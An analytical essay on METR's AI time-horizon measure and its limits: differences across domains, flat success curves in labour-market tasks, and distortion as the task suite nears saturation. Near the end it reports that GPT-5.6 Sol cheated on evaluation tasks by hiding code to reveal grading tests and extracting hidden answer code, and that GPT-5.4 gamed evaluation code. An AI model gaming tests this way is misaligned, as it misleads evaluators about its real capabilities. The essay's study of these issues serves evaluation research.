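Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. On the one-hour suite, raising the score from 10% to 90% takes about nine doublings of the horizon, or a little over three years at one doubling every 131 days. A benchmark that goes from 10% to 90% in months must have a steeper success curve or faster progress than the one-hour suite, perhaps because companies train their models on similar problems.

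### METR's horizons in other fields

Gregory Lewis had worried that a method which finds exponentials on every benchmark proves too much. Thomas Kwa replied that it doesn't find them on every benchmark, drawing on *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a study he and Vincent Cheng had published for METR in July 2025. They calculated horizons for benchmarks in science questions, competition maths, programming, computer use, video understanding and driving. Where only total scores were available for a benchmark, they estimated the horizon from the score using an assumed slope.

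In software, science questions and maths contests, the best models had horizons of roughly one to several hours, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, where a model operates a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

METR describes the result as similar exponential trends with different absolute horizons, and expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa attributed the low computer-use figures partly to poor perception. He also put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

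The doubling times for software and reasoning are compatible with METR's own, which were about three months for models since 2024 and a little over four for models since 2023. But a range of two to six months is wide. Over a year, doubling every six months multiplies the horizon by 4, while doubling every two months multiplies it by 64.

The assumed slope could account for some of that spread. On the one-hour suite, or any other suite whose tasks all have the same length t, the formula for the horizon is

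log h = log t + (1/β) × log[S / (1 − S)]

where S is the score. The slope β divides everything that depends on the score, so halving it doubles the growth rate. Suppose a model generation raises the score from 30% to 70% in a year. The horizon then doubles every 149 days if β is 1, every 105 days if it is 0.7 and every 75 days if it is 0.5. On a wide log-uniform suite, by contrast, the slope hardly matters in the middle of the range.

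Many of the benchmarks in METR's study cover a narrower range of task lengths than METR's suite. For those benchmarks, a doubling time calculated from total scores depends heavily on a slope taken from METR's own tasks. It is still evidence that scores rose quickly, but it can't show that hours are the right scale for that field, because the calculation assumes they are.

Kwa also offered Lewis evidence that doesn't depend on a success curve. Models went from scoring nothing to saturating MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and then the AIME, a harder American contest, and were by then succeeding at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The AIME allows an average of 12 minutes per question (three hours for 15), and the Olympiad allows 90 (nine hours for six). So models mastered the contests in order of how much time each gives people per problem. But three contests are far too few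 to estimate a doubling time, and their problems differ in much more than length.

### Fields where longer tasks are barely harder

The comparison so far assumes that longer tasks are harder for models. This was barely true of the video questions in Kwa and Cheng's study, and according to Fithian, Kwa and Cheng doubted that the time horizon was a sound measure for them. One plausible reason is that a question about an hour-long video may depend on only a few seconds of it.

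A stranger case is OpenAI's software benchmark SWE-Lancer, which consists of freelance programming jobs with the prices that clients paid. OpenAI found that a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success rate, although price ought to be a decent proxy for the hours of engineering a job needs. Kwa reports this finding in his METR note and says he still doesn't know why. Prices also reflect urgency, scarce expertise and how much the client can afford, so they could be a poor proxy for hours. Even so, price should correlate somewhat with success if hours mattered as much on these jobs as on METR's tasks.

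Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of the question, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, which covers work well beyond software. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs, and kept tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They then wrote 12,078 specific examples of 6,648 tasks. Five language models from a pool of 41 answered each example. People with experience of the job said how long the task takes and rated each answer from 1 to 9, with 7 or more meaning that a manager would accept it without edits.

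The models' answers passed this bar 60% of the time, and task length made surprisingly little difference. For frontier models in mid-2024, the fitted success rate fell from 67% on tasks of about six minutes to 44% on tasks of about five days. That range covers about ten doublings, so a narrow spread of lengths can't explain the weak effect. When Mertens and colleagues fitted separate curves to 22 groups of occupations, only 11 showed a statistically significant decline with length.

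They also reran the analysis on METR's data. A task ten times as long lowered the log-odds of success by 1.08 there, compared with 0.27 in their own survey. (In natural logarithms, the METR figure is a slope of about 0.47. This is flatter than METR's fits for individual models, which is what one would expect if it lumps strong and weak models together.)

### A fast doubling time with little behind it

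Mertens and colleagues estimate that the task length at which frontier models reached a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, or about 82 days, between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. That is close to METR's 89 days for models since 2024, but the similarity alone doesn't show that two independent tests agree.

The success rates tell a different story:

| | METR's tasks | Labour-market tasks |
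|---|---|---|
| Success on a task 10 times as long, if the shorter one is at 60% | 34% | 53% |
| Horizon's doubling time | 89 days | about 82 days |
| Growth in the odds of success at a fixed task length | about 3.8 times a year | about 1.4 times a year |

For METR's tasks, the last row follows from the other rows; for the labour-market tasks, it follows from the rise in success on 1.5-hour tasks from 60% to 70% in five quarters. Models improved much less on the labour-market tasks, but success on those tasks falls only slowly with length, so the small improvement lengthened the horizon considerably. If success had fallen with length as steeply as it does on METR's tasks, the same improvement would have doubled the horizon about every 11 months.

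Mertens and colleagues give the same warning about flat curves. They prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which rose 8 to 10 percentage points a year across the whole range of task lengths.

The horizon lengths this survey implies are also odd. Frontier models in mid-2024 would have had a 50% horizon in the tens of hours, when METR's best measurements were still under an hour. But their 80% horizon stayed below about five minutes through late 2025. With a slope this flat, the 50% horizon is tens of thousands of times the 80% horizon, whereas the two differed by a factor of four to six in METR's original study. Knowing that such a model had a 50% horizon of 20 hours would therefore be very little help in deciding which tasks to give it.

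Lewis's worry was partly right, because the formula will return a horizon and an impressive doubling time even for tasks whose length barely matters. Kwa's reply still holds, because plotting success against length shows that the horizon is a bad summary of such tasks, as METR found with videos. But researchers need to make that check before relying on a horizon. If they drop the benchmarks on which length doesn't predict success, the remaining ones can show how fast horizons grow when length does predict success, but not how often it does.

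### Why the two curves differ

Some of the gap might arise because Mertens and colleagues used times that workers reported, and random errors in those times make a curve look flatter than it is. They calculate that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to hide a slope as steep as METR's, which they consider implausible. Their survey also has no tasks as trivial as METR's shortest ones, but METR's slope was still 0.99 without those tasks, so this difference explains almost none of the gap.

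Pooling models with very different horizons could also flatten the curve, so Mertens and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each model. A few of these were steeper than the pooled curve, but still much flatter than METR's.

They think a more important reason is that METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, while many office tasks can be done acceptably in different ways. This is plausible, but subject matter alone can't be the reason, because the slope among computer and mathematical occupations was 0.29, almost the same as in the whole survey.

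The form of the work may matter more than the field. METR's agents use tools over many steps and have to produce something that passes a check. In the labour-market survey, a model got all the relevant information in its prompt and wrote a single answer of no more than 700 words, which a person read. It never had to open files, use software or ask a colleague questions. An agent on a long METR task has many chances to make a mistake that ruins the result. An equivalent mistake in a short plan or report may matter less, and the person judging it may not notice.

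The word limit is a less obvious explanation. If longer tasks need longer answers, the limit should have lowered scores most on the long tasks and made the curve steeper. Mertens and colleagues also found that 84% of the answers were under 600 words, so the limit didn't constrain most of them.

Their data contain one sign that hours measure something about the models as well as the tasks. Large models beat small ones by more on short tasks than on long ones, whereas newer frontier models beat older ones by about the same amount, in log-odds, at every length. METR assumes the second pattern when it fits curves with a shared slope, and the pattern held here even though the slope was so different. Steady improvement across all lengths is therefore compatible with either kind of curve, and with almost any doubling time.

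### One model, many horizons

A horizon also depends on the lengths of the tasks in a benchmark. The simple computer tasks in OSWorld take people a median of about 112 seconds. Epoch AI reported in an older essay that the best systems scored a little over 40% on it. If every task took exactly 112 seconds, a 40% score would imply a horizon of about a minute (50 to 75 seconds for slopes between 0.5 and 1).

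The people tested on OSWorld scored about 73%. The same calculation, with a slope of 0.7, would give them a horizon of less than eight minutes, though people can use a computer for longer than that. The estimate stays close to two minutes because the benchmark's tasks are about that long, and some of the people's failures presumably had nothing to do with task length.

When every task has the same length and the slope is 0.7, any score between 25% and 75% gives a horizon within a factor of five of that length. So unless the models' scores are very high or very low, a benchmark of two-minute tasks will tend to give horizons of minutes, and one of two-hour tasks, horizons of hours.

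Benchmark designers make such middling scores likely. Kwa says in his METR note that METR, like most developers, mainly writes tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two. In a field where models are weak, those tasks will be short, so the resulting horizon partly reflects what the models can do, but it also reflects the designer's guess about what they will soon be able to do.

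A 40- to 100-fold gap between software and computer use is still real. A model that passes most hour-long programming tasks and fails most two-minute tasks on a screen is worse at the second kind of work, relative to people. But a time horizon depends on the set of tasks as well as the model, just as a person's running speed depends on the distance and the surface. Claude therefore has no single time horizon, and its horizons on different sets of tasks may differ by a factor of a hundred.

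This problem affects the growth rate less. If computer-use horizons are always 60 times shorter than software horizons, both have the same doubling time. That's why METR puts more weight on the similar trends than on the levels. However, the rate would be distorted if designers kept replacing easy benchmarks with ones that have longer tasks and someone joined the results into a single series, because task lengths would then rise along with the models' abilities.

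### Horizons and the Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a different kind of comparison because it doesn't use data on how long tasks take humans. Ho and colleagues, who set out the method, say it doesn't assume how capabilities change over time. So, as with METR's horizons, nothing in the calculation forces the index to rise steadily from year to year.

The index has arbitrary units, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, the 20-point gap between the two models would correspond to four doublings, a sixteenfold increase in the horizon.

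The same rule converts Epoch AI's 14 points a year since the first reasoning models into 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. Its 6 points a year for non-reasoning models becomes one doubling about every 300 days. METR's doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 is about 4.1 doublings a year. Both measures show fast progress, but METR's rate is nearly 50% faster than Epoch AI's rate since the first reasoning models.

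If the logarithm of the horizon were an exact straight-line function of the index, both would also have sped up by the same percentage at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that the index sped up six months earlier than METR's horizons and by more than twice as much. Estimates of when a trend changes slope are noisy, so the gap may not mean much, but the 5-point rule is clearly approximate.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch, reports a much tighter correlation. It uses a version of the index that Anthropic publishes in its reports on new models, which follows Epoch's method but adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Anthropic gave the results only as a plot, so the consultant read the values off it and fitted a straight line relating them to the logarithm of METR's horizons, with an R² above 0.99.

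The line predicts a 50% horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's results can't show whether the 40-hour prediction is right, because its longest task takes 30 hours. The predicted 80% horizons, 2.6 and 5.5 hours, are a better test because they fall well within the range of METR's task lengths.

An R² that high is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic's models improved from one release to the next on both measures, and any two series that climb steadily will correlate strongly. The harder test is whether a model that is ahead of the trend on one measure is also ahead on the other. A handful of models from one company can't show much about that, especially as the company probably trained them in similar ways.

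### How much the agreement is worth

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. One would therefore expect METR's horizons to track an index built from other tests even if their values in hours were meaningless.

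Rank correlations also don't measure growth rates. They depend only on the order of the models, which is the same whether one plots a score, a horizon or the logarithm of a horizon. Two benchmarks could rank the models identically even if one showed steady progress and the other showed progress slowing almost to a stop.

METR's tasks are mostly programming, and Epoch AI's index, though broader, also relies on many maths and coding benchmarks. Epoch notes that companies have deliberately tried to improve their models in both subjects. Kwa adds in his METR note that anything a computer can grade can also become training material, so it is hard to build a gradable benchmark that doesn't overestimate performance on real work. If such training raised scores on both METR's tasks and Epoch's benchmarks, their agreement would be real, but it wouldn't show that AI was improving at the same rate in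 other kinds of work.

The index can support part of METR's claim. It doesn't use human task times, yet it rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the horizon, so the improvement isn't an artifact of METR's success curve. But without human times, the index can't show that a given improvement should count as a doubling. Fithian describes this as a trade-off. Leaving out human time lets Epoch combine many benchmarks but makes the resulting number harder to interpret.

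The labour-market survey is closer to independent evidence, since people rather than programs graded the answers and the tasks came from nearly every kind of office work. It also found rapid improvement, but scores rose 8 to 10 points a year on short and long tasks alike, and task length in hours added almost nothing to the description of that improvement.

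## How a nearly solved task suite caps and distorts the horizon

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and by early 2026 it was running short of them. In his January note for METR, Thomas Kwa warned that the lack of tasks over two hours was becoming a problem, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later.

### Fewer points for each doubling

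The score formula for the idealised suite (log-uniform from 1 second to 30 hours, with a slope of 0.7) shows how the problem grows:

| 50% horizon | Score | Gain over the row above | Horizon if the score were 2 points lower or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 70% | | 47 minutes to 1 hour 18 minutes |
| 4 hours | 80% | 10 points | 3 to 5.4 hours |
| 16 hours | 88% | 8.5 points | 11 to 24 hours |
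| 64 hours | 94% | 6 points | 37 to 134 hours |
| 256 hours | 97.5% | 3 points | 97 to 3,000 hours |

Each row has four times the horizon of the row above, but the gain in score shrinks from 10 points to 3. Two points is four or five tasks out of 228, which a model could easily gain or lose through luck. At one hour, an error of that size changes the horizon by less than a third. At 64 hours, it can more than double the horizon, and at 256 hours, the range of possible horizons is so wide that the top is about 30 times the bottom.

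The last two horizons are also longer than any task in the suite. They come from extending the fitted success curve past 30 hours, where there are no results, so they depend heavily on the slope. The 94% score in the table gives a horizon of 64 hours if the slope is 0.7, but 32 hours if it is 1 and 194 hours if it is 0.5. With the same three slopes, a score of 70% always gives between 55 and 75 minutes. A model that passed every task would have no finite horizon, because a longer horizon would always fit its results better.

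METR's error bars for Opus 4.6 are lopsided, as one would expect near the ceiling. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than five times the estimate, while the lower end is a little under half of it. On the idealised suite, horizons of 5.3, 12 and 66 hours correspond to scores of 82%, 87% and 94%, which are much more evenly spaced.

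In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of around five hours. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its interval stretched from roughly the older model's horizon to far above 40 hours. The measurement was therefore compatible with anything from almost no progress since Opus 4.5 to more progress than Cotra had expected in the whole year. Lee quotes Cotra's colleague David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but still decided that her forecasts had been much too conservative.

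### What else moves the estimate

When a model's horizon is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, results on much shorter tasks can change it a lot. In Alex Barry's March 2026 test for METR, for example, changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9.

This happens because the likelihood heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The penalty for a failure is −log(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success. It rises from 0.7 when p is 50% to 6.9, about ten times as much, when p is 99.9%. A few careless failures on trivial tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve, which moves its 50% point to a longer task length.

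Failures on very long tasks would normally limit this effect by keeping the curve low at long task lengths, but the suite has no tasks over 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 passed many of the longest ones. Barry found that correcting the short tasks substantially lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 but not those of other models.

The correction also nearly doubled Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, to over two hours. The two horizons imply that the curve's slope rose from about 0.6 to more than 0.9. The new curve predicts more success than the old one on tasks shorter than five or six hours and less success on longer tasks, although the model's results on the longer tasks are the same in both fits.

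The mistaken penalty on steep slopes, which METR removed that same month, worked the same way. It flattened the curves, which moves a strong model's 50% point towards longer tasks and a weak model's towards shorter ones. This raised the horizons of recent models and tended to lower those of the weakest, making growth look slightly faster than it was.

Barry also tried curves that are less affected by careless failures. One used the Cauchy distribution, whose thick tails keep the predicted success rate on easy tasks from getting close to 100%. Others minimised squared errors, so that no single failure could add more than 1 to the total error. A few assumed no formula, such as a rolling average over all tasks within a factor of two in length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

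#### Errors in the task lengths

Mistakes in the recorded task lengths also push up the longest horizons. Overestimates and underestimates roughly balance in the middle of a log-uniform suite, but not at the top. Some tasks listed at 30 hours really take 10, but there are hardly any 90-hour tasks that METR could have listed at 30 by mistake. The longest listed times are therefore probably too high, and a model that passes those tasks gets credit for more hours than it should.

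Barry estimated the effect with SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). Because the noise in the human times can't be removed, Barry added random errors of various sizes, fitted horizons to 200 altered datasets for each size, and extrapolated the trend back to zero noise. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% lower than before. Its 80% horizon rose by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

The backward step is uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contained, the 50% horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. Barry couldn't rule out that the right correction for frontier models is zero, or that it is as large as 60%.

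A simpler test treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%. Some models still stayed above eight hours, and Barry took this as a sign that wild overestimates of the longest tasks aren't responsible for the long horizons. That is reasonable, but Opus 4.6 still has a horizon of more than 10 hours on tasks now capped at eight. The test can't show whether 10 hours is right, because the estimate lies beyond the data.

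#### Five tasks out of 228

Leaving out the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mostly because this removed RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks are only 2% of the suite, but at eight hours each they are among the few that determine the task length at which a strong model's success rate falls. On four of them, Opus 4.5 passed between none and half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed nearly all. A large part of the apparent improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 therefore comes from these four tasks.

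The table shows which way each change moves the horizons:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Turn failures under 15 minutes into successes (Opus 4.6) | 12 hours to 9 | Almost doubles |
| Remove the penalty on steep slopes (recent models) | Down by up to 20% | Up |
| Use other reasonable curves (recent models) | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Correct for noise in task lengths (Opus 4.6) | Down by about 36% | Up by about 9% |
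| Cap task lengths at 8 hours (recent models) | Down by 10–15% | Little change |
| Leave out public tasks | Down by 40% for Opus 4.6, within 5–10% for most others | Down for many recent models |

These reductions overlap, so adding them would overstate their combined effect. The curve with one shared slope already gives Opus 4.6 a lower horizon, and correcting for noise lowers it by only another 6%. After the noise correction, the four curves for which Barry reports a result give horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Excluding the public tasks lowers that range to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, close to the bottom of METR's interval.

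Barry still thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of these modelling decisions. But nearly all of them shift the estimate in the same direction, so seven or eight hours is probably a better guess for Opus 4.6's horizon than twelve.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

With Claude Mythos Preview, METR reached the limit of what its task suite can measure. It reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long.

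Outsiders had already tried to predict the horizon. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) related METR's horizons for 19 models to their general capability scores and predicted about 16 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and predicted 87 hours. The calculation from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index gave about 40 hours.

We can't tell these predictions apart from METR's result. On the idealised suite, models with horizons of 16, 40 and 87 hours would fail about 26, 17 and 11 of the 228 tasks, so increasing the horizon from one working week to about two would prevent only about six failures.

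*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also notes that Mythos Preview completed two of the three tasks in Anthropic's own tests that would take an expert more than 40 hours, and infers that its horizon is probably over 40 hours. But three tasks are very weak evidence. With a slope of 0.7, a model with a 16-hour horizon has about a one-in-three chance of passing a 40-hour task. If the tasks are independent, it would pass at least two of three more than a quarter of the time.

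METR added Mythos Preview to its measurements page on 8 May 2026, along with the warning about values above 16 hours. The page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a horizon estimate. METR says it publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR can stand behind the number. In October, Fithian still described Mythos as the chart's last point.

The next model METR reported on, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, raised a different difficulty. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

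| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

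Cheating distorts a model's horizon much more when the benchmark is nearly solved. Sol's horizons of 11.3 and 270 hours correspond to scores of about 87% and 98% on the idealised suite. If the same 11-point dispute concerned a model that scored 50%, its horizon would be either 5.5 minutes or about 20 minutes, a difference of less than fourfold, compared with at least 24-fold for Sol.

None of the three rules is obviously right, either. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success assumes that the model could have solved every task it cheated on.

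METR concluded that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was sensible, given that the horizon measurement was broken. But if evaluators use the trend to judge a new model's capabilities, they can't then use that model to test the trend.

A similar problem may have affected GPT-5.4 a few months earlier. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article, reports a horizon of 5.7 hours under METR's normal rules and 13 hours if the model's exploits count. If those numbers are right, the way cheating was counted changed GPT-5.4's horizon far less than Sol's, though Sol also cheated more.

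### How saturation hides changes of pace

Suppose the best model has a 16-hour horizon. In six months, the horizon will reach 30 hours if it doubles every 200 days, or 66 hours if it doubles every 89 days. On the idealised suite, these outcomes differ by three points of score, or about seven tasks. If the model had started at 15 minutes, the same growth rates would have led to 28 and 62 minutes, and the gap would have been about 14 tasks.

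So a nearly solved suite provides half as much evidence about the pace of progress, just as the estimates become more sensitive to everything else, and a real speed-up could go unnoticed. If METR had kept reporting "at least 16 hours" for each new model, a chart of those lower bounds would have gone flat however fast the models improved. Faulty tasks can produce a similar plateau. If 2% of the tasks are impossible to pass, the score cannot exceed 98%, which corresponds to a horizon of about 360 hours on the idealised suite with a fixed slope.

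The chart can also show a speed-up that isn't real. The rise from Opus 4.5's five hours to Opus 4.6's 12 hours implies a doubling time of about two months. If Opus 4.6's horizon is really the noise-corrected 7 hours 38 minutes and Opus 4.5's stays at five hours, the doubling time is about four months. The true doubling time should be between these two figures, because Opus 4.5's horizon is probably a little too high as well. Lee concluded in April that nobody could say whether the acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact.

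The trend since 2019 is much less affected. Horizons doubled more than 14 times between GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.6's 12 hours, and the noise correction would remove only about two-thirds of one doubling. Kwa thinks the long-run growth rate matters more than the horizon of any particular model. But the argument over whether progress sped up after 2024 depends on a much shorter period, and many of the models from that period are close to the ceiling.

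The Indian Express reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, rather than its own time horizons, to investigate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Such an index is easier to maintain because its maintainers can add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on the old ones, without paying people to complete every task while being timed.

A company can also track success on its own researchers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The odds of success roughly tripled in both groups in seven months, and both success rates are still far enough below their ceiling that a change of pace would be visible. OpenAI's mix of tasks isn't comparable with METR's, and success varied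 widely within it, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, argues from OpenAI's data that the 80% horizon for real research work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This may be right, but the essay compares the data with extrapolations of METR's chart, which had no reliable new points over the summer. The comparison therefore can't show whether progress on METR's own tasks slowed too.

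### Does the 80% horizon escape?

The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it stays within the suite's range of task lengths for longer. With a slope of 0.7, it is about a seventh as long and reaches any given length nearly three doublings later. At METR's recent doubling times of 89 to 131 days, that is a delay of eight to twelve months. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only a little over an hour, and the suite still has plenty of both shorter and longer tasks.

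Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so results on long tasks affect the 80% horizon even when they are no evidence of the model's reliability on short ones. Kwa admits that a model can lower its 80% horizon by doing better on tasks it usually fails.

The first invented model from earlier made eight attempts at each of four tasks, lasting 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes, and passed 8, 6, 2 and 0 of them. Its 50% horizon was 32 minutes and its 80% horizon was 16. If it also passed two attempts at the longest task and its other results stayed the same, its 50% horizon would rise to 47 minutes, but its 80% horizon would fall to 13, because the extra successes flatten the curve. A model that has nearly solved the suite has little room to improve except on long tasks, so its progress there can hold down its 80% horizon.

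Most of the problems Barry studied make the 80% horizon too short. Careless failures on trivial tasks flatten the curve, and noise in the task lengths shortens the horizon further. For example, if METR lists a four-hour task as taking half an hour, a model that fails it appears unreliable on easy work.

Still, an error that affects every model by a similar factor doesn't change the growth rate. Barry's noise correction raised 80% horizons fairly consistently across models, but barely affected 50% horizons until Opus 4.5. The 80% trend should therefore be less distorted by this kind of noise, even if the 80% horizons are too short. METR can also keep measuring 80% horizons for longer before it runs out of sufficiently hard tasks.

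Measuring horizons at still higher success rates doesn't help. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 very diverse tasks at each length, more than METR has at all lengths combined. Fewer than 1% of the tasks could be allowed to be broken, because if 2% were, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people on them reliably.

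### The cost of longer tasks

METR had already renewed the suite once, with version 1.1 in January 2026. The new version had more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or more, which made the longest horizon estimates more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from more than four times its estimated horizon on the original suite to 2.3 times on version 1.1. The improvement lasted only weeks, until Opus 4.6 was measured with a ratio of 5.5.

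Keeping up with the models would take a much bigger effort. If horizons double every 89 to 131 days, they grow by a factor of 7 to 17 each year. To stay equally far ahead of the models, a suite whose longest tasks take 30 hours would need tasks of roughly 200 to 500 hours a year later, which is five weeks to three months of full-time work.

The hours needed to time people on the tasks grow even faster than the number of tasks. One attempt at every task in a log-uniform suite of 228 tasks, from 1 second to 30 hours, would take about 590 hours of human work. Extending the suite to 240 hours at the same density would require only 41 more tasks, but one attempt at each would take about 4,100 hours. METR typically has about four attempts per task, according to Fithian, and at that rate the extension would take one person about eight years of full-time work. On a log-uniform suite, each further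 doubling of the maximum length adds about as many hours as all the shorter tasks combined.

This assumes that people finish, but nearly half of the attempts at the longer tasks in the original study failed. If someone gives up on a task after six weeks, METR has paid for six weeks of work and has no completion time to use.

Kwa writes that building the tasks and timing people on them were so expensive that METR did only as much as it needed for a robust result. METR already uses expert estimates instead of measured times for 29% of the version 1.1 tasks. It could extend the suite cheaply by estimating the lengths of all the new tasks, but about a fifth of researchers' estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four. Errors of that size would have little effect on a trend that covers 14 doublings, but they would matter a great deal to someone trying to find out whether the latest doubling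 took three months or five.

### How the choice of tasks could shape the trend

METR prefers tasks that models may be able to do within a year or two. Kwa acknowledges that this preference could introduce a selection bias, even though METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models.

The bias comes from how designers choose long tasks, not from the tasks' length. If METR added a representative sample of tasks that take 30 to 100 hours, models would pass them once they were good enough, and the fitted horizon would reflect that. But a designer who wants a two-week project that models may soon manage will tend to choose a self-contained one with clear instructions and a result that a computer can grade. Such projects are probably easier for AI than most projects that take a person two weeks.

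If this selection becomes stronger as tasks get longer, it makes growth look too fast. Suppose there is no bias at one hour, but a 32-hour task in the suite is only as hard for AI as a typical 16-hour task, and the bias grows evenly with each doubling in between. If the true horizon on typical tasks rises from one hour to 16, the measured horizon rises from one hour to 32. The measured horizon doubles five times instead of four, so the measured growth rate is a quarter too high.

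Choosing tasks that current models fail can also steepen the trend. Some of these tasks are hard for any AI, while others expose a weakness specific to the models available at the time. If a suite has too many tasks that target such a weakness, those models look worse than they are, and when companies fix the weakness, the next models seem to improve more than they did. The lower horizons of older models and higher horizons of newer ones on version 1.1 fit this pattern, but they aren't enough to establish that selection was responsible.

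Neither bias guarantees an exponential, since models could take much longer to solve a set of tasks than METR expected. Version 1.1 was close to saturation within weeks of its release, but this is weak evidence that models beat the designers' expectations, because METR drew part of it from existing HCAST tasks that it had left out of the original study. The release date is therefore a poor guide to how long those tasks had gone unsolved.

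One check is to run old models on each new suite. METR did this for version 1.1, and the shifts in the models' horizons showed how much the trend depended on the tasks. This check gets harder as the tasks get longer. GPT-4 would fail virtually every 100-hour task, so its results couldn't help connect a suite of such tasks to earlier suites. That connection would have to come from recent models and from tasks that both suites share.

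METR's November 2026 update tries to extend the suite past its old limits with far longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that the relevant capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at work requiring judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

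*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* complains that automatic grading steers benchmarks towards neat, clear-cut problems. Asking models to design evaluations helps address this, because people have to judge the results. But a task that every model fails is no more useful for locating a horizon than one that every model passes. To estimate the length of judgement tasks that models complete half the time, METR would need easier versions of the same kind of work, with human times for each.

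## What human time tells us that a percentage score does not

On the idealised suite (log-uniform from 1 second to 30 hours, with a slope of 0.7), a model with a one-month horizon (167 working hours) would score about 97%, and one with a one-year horizon would score just over 99%. An AI that can do a year's work is presumably far more valuable than one that can do a month's, but their scores would differ by less than three points. A horizon in hours would show the twelvefold difference if METR had tasks long enough to measure it, but METR's estimates are already unreliable near the top of its current suite.

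### The case for hours

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) calls human time a "common currency" because it measures very different tests in the same unit. Ord points out that forecasters can follow progress within one benchmark, but models often solve it within a couple of years. The next benchmark then starts a new scale, because 60% on one test has no fixed relation to 60% on another.

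Tasks that take people the same amount of time aren't necessarily equally hard for AI. Ord mentions simple spatial puzzles that people solve quickly and AI can't, and rote mathematics that takes people an extremely long time and a computer very little. Still, measuring tasks in hours makes such gaps easier to describe. We can interpret the claim that horizons for computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, whereas a 20-point gap between scores on two unrelated tests could mean almost anything.

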